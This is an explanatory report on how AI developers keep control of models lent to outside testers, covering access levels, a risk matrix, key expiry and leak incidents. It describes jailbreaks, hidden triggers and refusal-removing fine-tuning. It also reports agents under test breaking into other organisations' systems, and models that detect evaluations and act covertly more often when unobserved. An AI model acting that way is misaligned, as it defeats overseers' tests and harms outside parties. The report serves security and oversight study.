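# Keeping control of AI models while outside testers use them

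## What it means to lend a model and keep control of it

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, often let outside organisations test those models, in many cases before the public can use them. The tester may receive a version without safety filters, or access to the model's inner workings that paying customers don't get. The developer is lending out something valuable and possibly dangerous, so it must decide how much control to keep. The model may leak or do damage if the developer keeps too little control, but too much may cause the tester to miss the dangers the test was meant to find.

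### Models, agents and sandboxes

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Running the model means using these numbers to compute a reply to input text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, retrain it and pass it on without asking the developer. Developers of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini therefore keep the weights on servers they control and offer hosted access through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's program sends a request over the internet with a secret key that identifies the customer, and gets back a reply without receiving the weights.

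Many tests now concern agents, which are models connected to tools and run in a loop. A program describes a task to the model, and the model replies with a command, say to list the files on a computer. The program carries out the command, sends back the result as the next request, and repeats this until the task ends, which can take hundreds of steps. OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), calls the structure around the model its harness, and warns that the choice of harness can determine whether an ability shows up in a test at all. The commands usually run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. So the model runs in one place while its commands take effect in another, and the two places may belong to different organisations.

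### Who the testers are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. METR's *Updates* list its 2026 work, which includes pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a wider study of risk, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts a good deal of free model use from them.

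Other testers have a narrower focus. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a survey of the field for the British defence think tank RUSI, includes both. The survey, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its risk analysis excludes testing by government regulators.

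Governments also test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it assessed between 2023 and 2025. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Commerce Department explains that the name changed because a presidential order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch.

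Some of the tests measure dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to carry out a cyberattack without human help. Others measure propensities, such as a tendency to deceive or to sabotage work. In safeguard tests, experts try to get past the model's protections by persuading or tricking it. Uplift studies measure how far a malicious person would get with the model's help.

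Developers run such tests themselves and know their own systems better than any outsider does. They still have reasons to let outsiders test, because commercial pressure and speed leave blind spots, and a safety claim is more credible when somebody else has checked it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, adds that outsiders supply methods and staff that a developer lacks. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise to give independent evaluators enough access, information and time, though the code does not define what access is "appropriate".

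Elsewhere the arrangement depends largely on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed. It is also not always clear who a tester reports to, so a developer that lends a model to a government body may also be lending it to parts of the government that the agreement does not name. For example, CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

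### Why testers ask for more than the public gets

When a tester asks a released chatbot for help with a pathogen and it refuses, the tester learns only that the refusal worked against that wording. The tester still doesn't know whether the model could have answered, which for some threats matters most, because a thief who stole the weights could train the refusals away. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, therefore asked developers to share versions without filters or harmlessness training, and ideally to let testers train the model further. Such versions have since become common in government testing, and NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

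A test can inform the decision to release a model only if it happens before the release, so testers often work on development checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. They rarely have much time with them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

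Testers also want to see how a model arrives at its answers. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate reasoning. In a test of GPT-5.5, for example, Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its deployment, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model answered correctly anyway, which would have looked reassuring on its own. But the traces contained clear signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs.

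The general case for deeper access goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside audits of the leading closed models consisted almost entirely of black-box testing, in which the auditor sends questions and reads answers. Casper and colleagues contrasted this with white-box access, which opens up the weights and the computations inside the model, and with "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. (Charnock and colleagues later combined such distinctions into a three-step scale, AL1 to AL3.)

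They argue that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. A finite set of questions can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, rule one out. The auditor's choice of questions also skews the result, and a developer that knows the questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access helps because an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards failure. Such searches have found strings of apparent gibberish that defeat a model's safeguards and that no human would think to type.

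Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor who can only ask questions can only collect conversations in which it does not. One with access to the internals can check whether the model internally represents a user as conservative or liberal, and if it does not, pandering is much less likely. The argument for letting auditors fine-tune a model, or train it further on new data, is less speculative because it does not require anyone to understand the network. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can bring back abilities that safety training had only hidden, so an auditor can use it to find out which abilities remain.

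Within weeks, a professional algorithm auditor disagreed in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), arguing that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find the cause. The auditor adds that black-box auditors don't have to guess which inputs matter, because they can use historical records of how a system treated real people. This works well for a hospital's scoring system with years of decisions behind it, but much less well for an unreleased model, which has no such records, or for a harm too serious to allow even once. Still, Casper and colleagues grant that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that a full analysis of large networks remains out of reach. Three of them also worked at Apollo Research, which as a tester stands to gain from wider access. The case for giving testers safeguards-off versions and fine-tuning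 looks solid, but is weaker for handing over everything.

Casper and colleagues proposed ways for auditors to examine a model without developers handing over everything. Auditors could run their analyses through a specialised API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, under confidentiality terms like those in financial auditing. They argued that these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that employees already pose. But they admitted that nobody yet knew how to build an API that was comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once, because users can reconstruct the weights from some outputs that look harmless.

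### Four powers

A lender wants to keep four powers: to see what the tester and the model do, to limit those actions, to stop them, and to take the model back.

Seeing mostly means keeping logs of requests and replies. Testers have most reason to resent this power, because a developer that reads the test questions can train the next model on them. Limiting covers which version the tester gets, how many requests it may send, which tools the model may use and how long access lasts. Limits can also make test results misleading. OpenAI reports that when the UK institute raised an agent's budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Capping the budget at 10 million would have made the loan safer but understated what the agent could do.

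Stopping means halting a model while it is working, and it matters most with agents, which can do a lot in a few minutes. Taking back, or revocation, means ending the tester's access so that nothing usable stays behind. A developer can do one without the other. It can halt a runaway agent at night and let the tester resume in the morning, or cancel a tester's key while a program the agent launched an hour earlier keeps running. Revocation can also prevent other researchers from repeating a test, since they need the same model to remain available, as Charnock and colleagues stress. Without repetition, it is easier for a developer to publish only the runs that make its model look good.

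### Three places to run the model

How many of these powers the developer keeps during a loan depends most on where the model runs. In the simplest arrangement, the model runs on the developer's servers and the agent's tools run on the tester's machines. Every request goes through the developer's servers, so the developer can log it, refuse it or cancel the tester's access key. The developer sees the commands the model issues, but it learns what they did only from what the tester's program sends back, and it cannot directly control which networks the tester's sandbox can reach. If the tester works in the developer's building and the tools run there too, the developer can also see what the commands do, but the tester is somewhat less independent.

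A second possibility is a sealed environment that neither side fully controls. The usual candidate is a secure enclave, hardware that runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't access. The developer puts in the model, the tester puts in the test, and only the results that both have agreed on come out. The weights and the tester's questions both stay secret. For the largest models, this is still more a proposal than a routine practice. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools must first become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate.

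Finally, the developer can give the tester the weights. Meta did this in February 2023, when it distributed its model LLaMA to approved researchers. The weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, and Meta had no technical means of getting them back. Some government testing may raise the same issue, because CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments and NIST does not specify who holds the weights there.

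| Where the model runs | See | Limit | Stop | Take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the developer, with the agent's tools at the tester | Requests and replies; effects on the tester's machines only second-hand | Version, volume and duration, but not the reach of the tools | The model, but not programs it has already started | Yes, except for outputs the tester has saved |
| In a sealed environment | Only what both sides agreed to reveal | Through rules agreed beforehand | Only if those rules include a cut-off | Yes, while the seal holds |
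| At the tester, which holds the weights | Only what the tester reports | By contract | By asking | No; deletion rests on trust |

### Abuse, mistakes and models that overstep

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three sources of trouble, one of which is abuse, or "adversarial exploitation". The abuser could be the tester. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator using a version with its safeguards turned off to help with a cyberattack, though they think misconduct by testers is unlikely. The abuser could also be a thief. In 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR and used up about $600,000 in model credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no evidence that the attackers had reached sensitive information.

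Developers can also lose control of a model by mistake, as when a tester leaves a folder open or a developer forgets to close an account when the test ends. Hurel and colleagues classify the LLaMA leak as a mistake because Meta distributed the model without adequate protection, although the leak also required someone to post the file. Testers can help prevent such mistakes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename.

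The remaining source is the model itself, when it acts beyond its task. Hurel and colleagues mention this but largely set it aside to concentrate on human conduct. That choice looked more reasonable in May 2026 than in August, when *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described rogue agents that had breached companies only weeks before. Confidentiality terms and staff screening offer little protection here, since the tester is honest and its key is valid. Protection depends on someone noticing what the agent is doing and being able to act. When the model runs on the developer's systems and the tools run on the tester's, the tester can better see what the agent is doing to other machines, but the developer can more reliably stop it.

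## Levels of access and the risks that come with each

"Access to a model" can mean anything from a password for an unreleased chatbot to unrestricted use of a company's servers. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to define the phrase so that developers, testers and regulators could compare different access arrangements. They look at what the tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester about it, and how much time the tester gets.

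### What a tester can get

In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, even black-box access, the shallowest kind, includes several things that customers rarely see. The tester may get snapshots of the model from different points in training, its raw reasoning traces, and a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer may also let the tester switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and replies.

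Grey-box access lets the tester fine-tune the model on any data and see the probability the model assigned to each token it produced. White-box access adds the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input, and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. The tester can also choose the formula that fine-tuning optimises, and so push the model towards almost any behaviour.

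The information supplied with a model can change how testers interpret a test result. If a model fails to answer a question about explosives, for example, a tester who has seen its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) can check whether the developer told it to refuse. Information about the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results is also useful.

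Testers with three weeks or less mostly have to rely on tests they already have, which find the obvious problems. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again. But longer access also means the developer must assign staff to oversee it and may have to delay the model's release. If the developer keeps training the model in the meantime, the version it releases may differ from the one the testers examined.

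Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, snapshots, reasoning traces, helpful-only version, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the classifiers' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to the classifiers |
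| Information | System prompt, broad description of training data, design and performance of safeguards, the developer's assurances about its own tests | Settings used when the model runs, detailed description of the developer's test methods | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, the data used for safety training |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
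| Tests it allows | Measuring abilities with safeguards off, trying to get past safeguards | Measuring rare behaviour, bringing out hidden abilities by fine-tuning | Attacking the model's internal states, looking inside it for signs of deception |

AL2 makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 tries, or roughly three divided by the answer's probability, to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the interface reports probabilities for text that the tester supplies, the tester can enter the dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get its probability almost at once. This only works for wordings the tester has thought of. An outsider can also use these token probabilities to work out parts of the model's architecture, such as the width of its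 internal layers.

AL3 lets testers attack the model by changing its internal state directly, instead of searching for prompts that would have the same effect. In open models, such attacks have uncovered harmful abilities that questioning missed. Charnock and colleagues had to rely on open models for this evidence because, as far as they knew, no outside tester had yet tried white-box methods on a closed one.

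Charnock and colleagues would use AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the test. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers today. Their list for AL3 doesn't include a copy of the weights, so a developer could in principle provide AL3 access through the kind of specialised API that Casper and colleagues proposed.

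### What testers have received

In practice, outside testers have had shorter and less consistent access than they would under this scheme. They had one week each with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given testers more than 20 business days. Even AL1, which they regard as the minimum under the EU's code of practice, would therefore give testers about four times as long as Anthropic did.

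The deepest tests of closed models up to January 2026 were mostly pilots with the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo. According to a survey in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), these testers got hosted access, some reasoning traces, helpful-only versions of models, a few internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Some pilots that offered reasoning traces shared only selected examples. Early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch.

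OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, which is much less access than seeing the results themselves. OpenAI also told METR privately what it expected of its upcoming models, and METR used this to extend its analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max into the future. Government testers got more detail about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with scores, design details and known weaknesses.

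Charnock and colleagues call AL2 the current state of the art, but they base this on separate cases, such as OpenAI offering fine-tuning and token probabilities at various times. They cite no case in which a tester received everything AL2 includes. Four months later, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) still described reasoning traces as something testers could read when a developer made them available.

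Testers also face problems that contracts don't mention. Brundage and colleagues report very low request limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and mid-test updates that invalidate earlier results. When their servers are overloaded, some providers switch testers to a weaker version of the model without telling them. A tester who doesn't notice will report that the model is less capable than it is.

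### What the EU code asks for

According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. That chapter, the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety and Security* (2025), covers access in an appendix. The appendix promises testers "adequate access", including activations, gradients, token scores and reasoning traces "as appropriate", and the version with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks, which is weaker than a fixed minimum.

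Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" in the code can refer to best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own interpretation, and they concede that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

Two other passages support deeper access. Tests must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, so if a thief could fine-tune the model, the tester presumably should be able to as well. Tests must also minimise the risk that the model deceives the tester. But a developer can skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it looks for a qualified tester and fails to find one. A public call open for 20 business days can count as looking.

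The code also bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without the testers' express permission. This protects the test questions, but under the same appendix developers should take security measures when they grant deeper access, and logging is one of the most obvious. A developer that lends a helpful-only version therefore has to negotiate for records it would routinely keep for an ordinary customer. It has more freedom to choose who can access the weights, because the code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change them before release.

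### How much a test can establish

Deep access doesn't guarantee a good test, and a developer can open up one model while saying nothing about another. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far an outsider can rely on an auditor's conclusion rather than how much access the auditor had. The levels cover the company's conduct as well as its models.

An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests several versions of one system but largely trusts what the company says about it. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but it can't detect deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor interviews staff, repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model under test is the one customers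 get.

AAL-3 involves years of monitoring, white-box access to every model and the right to examine anything in the company. AAL-4 is meant to catch even a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat, using measures such as tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced.

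On this scale, nearly all the tests described so far are at or below AAL-1. When METR or Apollo reports that it found no dangerous behaviour, the finding applies to the version it received and the time it had for testing. It provides little evidence about models that the company did not share.

The two scales are similar but classify some kinds of access differently. AAL-1 includes the raw scores behind token probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for higher levels. Brundage and colleagues class reasoning traces as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class them as black-box. The term "grey-box access" in a contract therefore means very little unless the contract lists what it covers. The two papers also share two authors, and people from METR and Apollo helped to write the second, so the papers' agreement that testers need more access shouldn't count as two independent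 findings.

### Seven kinds of security risk

Neither scale shows a developer which level of access is most dangerous to grant. Hurel and colleagues tried to work this out in their study for RUSI. Between October and December 2025, they held three online workshops on what the risks are, how they vary with access and how to reduce them. The experts who took part included people from AI developers and testing organisations. Participants and other specialists then reviewed the drafts.

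The study arrives at seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.
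- **Jailbreak:** someone gets past the safeguards without altering the model, through clever wording or through instructions hidden in a document that the model reads.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out through a mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone gets hold of a tester's key or password.
- **Access persistence:** a tester's access still works after the agreed period, and someone exploits it.

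Hurel and colleagues add weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. HIGH means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. MED means the access helps meaningfully but is not the main route, and LOW means its contribution is indirect or limited.

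A HIGH rating doesn't mean that an attack is likely or would do great damage. For someone who can only send queries, jailbreaking is rated HIGH because it is done by sending queries. Theft is rated MED for the same person, although stealing a leading model would usually be far worse than a single jailbreak.

### Queries, write access and computing infrastructure

Three of the matrix's eight kinds of access show how the ratings work:

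| Risk | Queries | Write access to internals | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | MED | MED | MED |
| Capability reconstruction | LOW | – | LOW |
| Model manipulation | – | HIGH | MED |
| Jailbreak | HIGH | HIGH | LOW |
| Weaponisation | MED | HIGH | MED |
| Accidental exposure | LOW | MED | MED |
| Credential compromise | MED | MED | HIGH |
| Access persistence | MED | HIGH | HIGH |

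Someone who can only send queries can't change the model's weights, so manipulation isn't a risk at this level. They could still steal the model through distillation, but that takes a great many answers. Lingering access makes this easier, because someone can use a forgotten account to collect answers for months.

Write access lets someone change the model's internals, and Hurel and colleagues rate it the riskiest kind. Unlike the effect of a jailbreak, a change to the weights lasts beyond the session, so everyone who later uses that copy gets the altered model. Someone with write access can train away the refusals, plant a hidden trigger or disable a safety control.

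This reasoning is strongest when the tester can change the copy that customers will use. But the same row includes fine-tuning, which a developer can confine to a separate version that only the tester can reach. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The two judgements are easier to reconcile if the tester changes only a separate version, since that removes most of the danger to other users. The developer must still worry that the tester, or somebody with the tester's key, has a model that no longer refuses anything.

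Computing infrastructure means the servers and networks that run the model. An intruder there might infer secrets from side effects of the computation, tamper with the software that delivers the replies, or use the machines to run the model for harmful purposes at scale. Infrastructure access has two HIGH ratings, one for credentials, because server passwords are valuable targets, and one for persistence, because Hurel and colleagues regard this kind of access as the hardest to detect and revoke. Few tests require it, so withholding it usually hinders the tester little.

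Leaked credentials and lingering access make every other kind of access riskier. The harm a stolen key can do depends on what it gives access to. The key that attackers stole from METR in 2026 worked only on public models, so the known damage was a large bill. A key to a helpful-only version would have given them a model without refusals, and a key with write access would have let them change a model. Lingering access gives thieves more time, and there may be nobody watching an account after its test has ended, so Hurel and colleagues want keys to expire automatically whatever the test.

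### Weak points in the matrix

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative and open to revision. They don't include estimates of how often an attack happens or how much it costs. A developer can use the ratings as a checklist, but adding them up into a risk score would be a mistake.

Most of the real cases used to illustrate the categories did not arise from model testing. For theft, Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on its models' answers. For reconstruction, they cite a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets, and for manipulation, a criminal chatbot built on an open model. Their example of lingering access is a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to anyone, which is a case of accidental exposure. Only the leak of Meta's LLaMA involved approved outside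 researchers. These cases show that the attacks are possible, but not how often testers let them happen.

The matrix also has no row for models with the safeguards removed, although Charnock and colleagues include them in AL1 and government testers often receive them. A tester can get dangerous help from such a model simply by asking, so queries to it should rate HIGH for weaponisation by the study's own definition. Hurel and colleagues also write that lingering access amplifies threats at every level, but they mark it "not applicable" for three of the eight kinds of access.

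In Hurel and colleagues' risk table, the row with the fewest rated risks may matter most for agents. It covers the tools, network connections and access keys that surround a model. They rate it for only two risks, jailbreaks and lingering access. They mark credential theft and weaponisation "not applicable", even though an earlier table in the same study links this kind of access to stolen credentials.

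This gap exists partly because the matrix concentrates on human conduct. In the summer of 2026, agents under test broke into other organisations' systems without anyone needing to steal a key or jailbreak a model. A developer that had followed the matrix closely would have protected its weights and passwords, but might have paid little attention to what the agent could connect to.

The study leaves out government regulators too, although government institutes receive some of the deepest access. A government tester may be better protected against criminals than a small nonprofit, but it is a more attractive target for foreign spies. It may also be harder for a developer to inspect or sue, so the ratings for private testers can't be assumed to apply to government ones.

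### When too little access is the danger

The matrix covers only the risks of giving access, but withholding access can also be dangerous. Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI argued this in May 2026. They were concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well throughout a test and badly after release. A tester who saw only its answers would report that it was safe, and the developer might release it partly because of that report.

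An experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3 suggests that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. The researchers edited the model's reasoning while it worked and counted covert actions, in which a model secretly does something it shouldn't. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a second comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester with ordinary black-box access couldn't have run this experiment, because that access doesn't allow editing a model's reasoning.

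Reading a model's reasoning can reveal its suspicion of being tested only if the model writes that suspicion down. Anthropic looked inside its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Another Anthropic method, which translates activations into text, found unspoken signs 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

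Apollo Research concludes that testers must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the results of black-box tests. That goes further than the evidence. The o3 experiment shows a real effect, but only in one model, and editing a model's reasoning may disturb it in other ways. The readings of internal states are even less certain, because nobody can check them against what the model really recognised. The rates vary widely, from the 0.8% above to the 52% of runs in which GPT-5.5 suspected an alignment test. Apollo has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because it sells the kind of testing that deeper access would improve. But Anthropic has less to gain from opening its models to outsiders, and its own experiments also suggest that evaluation awareness affects test results.

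Apollo Research asks for less than the term "white-box access" suggests: raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. If a developer has a tool that makes its model less aware of being tested, outside testers should get an equivalent. More generally, they should get any access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outside testers don't need it.

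Under this rule of parity, nobody has to agree on a fixed level of access, and outsiders' access would deepen as developers' own methods improve. But a developer that tests its models superficially would have to give outsiders very little access. None of the requests requires a copy of the weights, and Apollo Research expects the sensitive work to take place in protected, isolated environments. Its case is therefore a good argument for deeper access on systems the developer controls, but a much weaker one for handing over the model.

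## Keys, logs and revocation when the developer hosts the model

When the model stays on the developer's servers, the tester gets a key to it rather than a copy. The developer can cancel a key quickly, so this is the easiest kind of access to revoke. But the developer first has to notice that something is wrong, which usually requires a record of what the tester does, and that record may contain the tester's secret test questions.

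### One tester's access from start to end

Suppose a developer lends an unreleased model for 20 business days to a nonprofit, which will measure how well the model breaks into computer systems. The developer first vets the tester. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the people involved and assessing the tester's security before giving it any access. Anthropic has made this step stricter since its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), outside partners must now meet set requirements before they run pre-release models without cyber safeguards.

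The two sides then sign a contract that sets the test's purpose and end date and requires the tester to report any breach of its systems. Hurel and colleagues would add a deadline, in hours, for telling the developer about dangerous abilities the tester discovers, and would require the tester to destroy its data. The data clause needs care because a tester that has deleted its transcripts can't defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

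Next, the developer issues the key. The server can't verify who is sending the key, so it treats anyone who sends it as the tester. Separate keys for each person or each test are safer than one for the whole organisation, because the developer can cancel one without stopping the rest of the work. Each key should also give access only to what its holder needs, which security engineers call least privilege. The nonprofit's key might work for only one version of one model, and only from the nonprofit's own network.

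The developer can also cap the number of requests per minute and the total cost. Software can enforce these caps because it only has to count, but limiting a key to its intended purpose is much harder. The nonprofit's test calls for code that breaks into a server, and a criminal with the nonprofit's key would ask for the same thing.

While the test runs, the developer's servers log the requests, and a person or a program reviews the log for anything unusual. The key should expire automatically after 20 business days. The developer then closes the team's accounts, and both sides check some weeks later that none are still open.

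Hurel and colleagues assign each of their controls either to the developer or to both sides. For stolen credentials and lingering access, the division looks like this:

| Risk | Developer | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and passwords | Login with a second proof of identity, hardware security keys, least privilege | Security training, monitoring for unusual use, shared security standards, an assessment of the tester's security, notice of any breach |
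| Access that outlasts the test | Automatic expiry | Regular checks of who still has access, checklists for closing accounts, an end date in the contract, a search for dormant accounts |

Software can carry out most of the developer's own tasks. The shared tasks are riskier, because each side may assume that the other is doing them. With dormant accounts, for example, the tester knows that a researcher left in March, but only the developer can see that somebody logged in as that researcher in April. The study doesn't divide the shared tasks further, so the contract should specify who does what. It could require the tester to report departures within a day and the developer to close the account the same day.

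### How much expiry helps

Expiry matters most when nobody has noticed a theft. Suppose a key lasts for L days before the developer replaces it, and a thief copies it at a random moment. That moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the key's life, so on average half of the life remains:

average usable time after the theft = L / 2

On average, a stolen 90-day key therefore stays usable for 45 days, and a stolen one-hour token (a temporary key) for 30 minutes. At the rate of the METR theft, about $600,000 in three weeks, 45 days of use would cost nearly $1.3 million and 30 minutes about $600.

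The average can mislead. Even if thefts happened at random times, a third of them would give the thief more than 60 days to use a 90-day key. In practice, a key is often most exposed when it is new and someone has just emailed it or pasted it into a settings file. A thief who copies it then gets almost the full 90 days.

The developer can also cancel a stolen key once somebody notices the theft. If noticing takes D days and the key lasts L days, where D is less than L, the thief can use the key for an average of D − D²/(2L) days. With three weeks to detection, a 90-day limit only cuts the average from 21 days to about 18.5, while a seven-day limit cuts it to 3.5. Expiry therefore does little about thefts the developer would have caught anyway, unless the key expires sooner than the developer is likely to notice.

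An agent test can run all night, so if tokens last only an hour, the tester's program has to keep fetching new ones. It proves its right to do so with a longer-lived credential called a refresh token. A thief who copies the refresh token can also fetch new tokens. If the refresh token lasts 90 days, the average time a thief has access is back to 45 days.

Hurel and colleagues describe an August 2025 attack on Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that connected to businesses' customer records at Salesforce. The attackers stole tokens, including refresh tokens, from Drift, copied large volumes of data and searched it for more passwords and keys.

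The refresh token therefore needs the strongest protection. The developer can tie it to a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret and never releases it, so that a copied token is useless on another machine. The developer can also make each refresh token work only once. If a thief copies one, the thief and the tester will eventually both try to use it, and the server can then cancel every token descended from it. Neither method helps much if the thief controls the tester's computer.

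A token's expiry time can also limit how fast a developer can revoke access. Some servers check only a token's digital signature and expiry time. This is quick, but the token keeps working until it expires, even if the developer has cancelled the account. With one-hour tokens, a developer may have to wait up to an hour to stop an agent, unless its servers also check a list of cancelled tokens.

### The contractor's login and Mythos Preview

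In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company offered it only to selected organisations. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

A longer extract from that report, in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, explains how the group got in. One member did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and software for that work. The group then guessed Mythos Preview's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. It knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup.

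Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the company had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The detailed account comes from an anonymous source, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. The source also claimed that the group involved could use other unreleased Anthropic models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

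The contractor evaluated models for a vendor that worked for Anthropic, whereas an outside tester like METR chooses its own questions and draws its own conclusions. *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, an AFP report in Daily Sabah, describes such vendors as helping with model development. The case therefore doesn't show that independent testers leak models, but it is relevant to them because they may hold similar logins.

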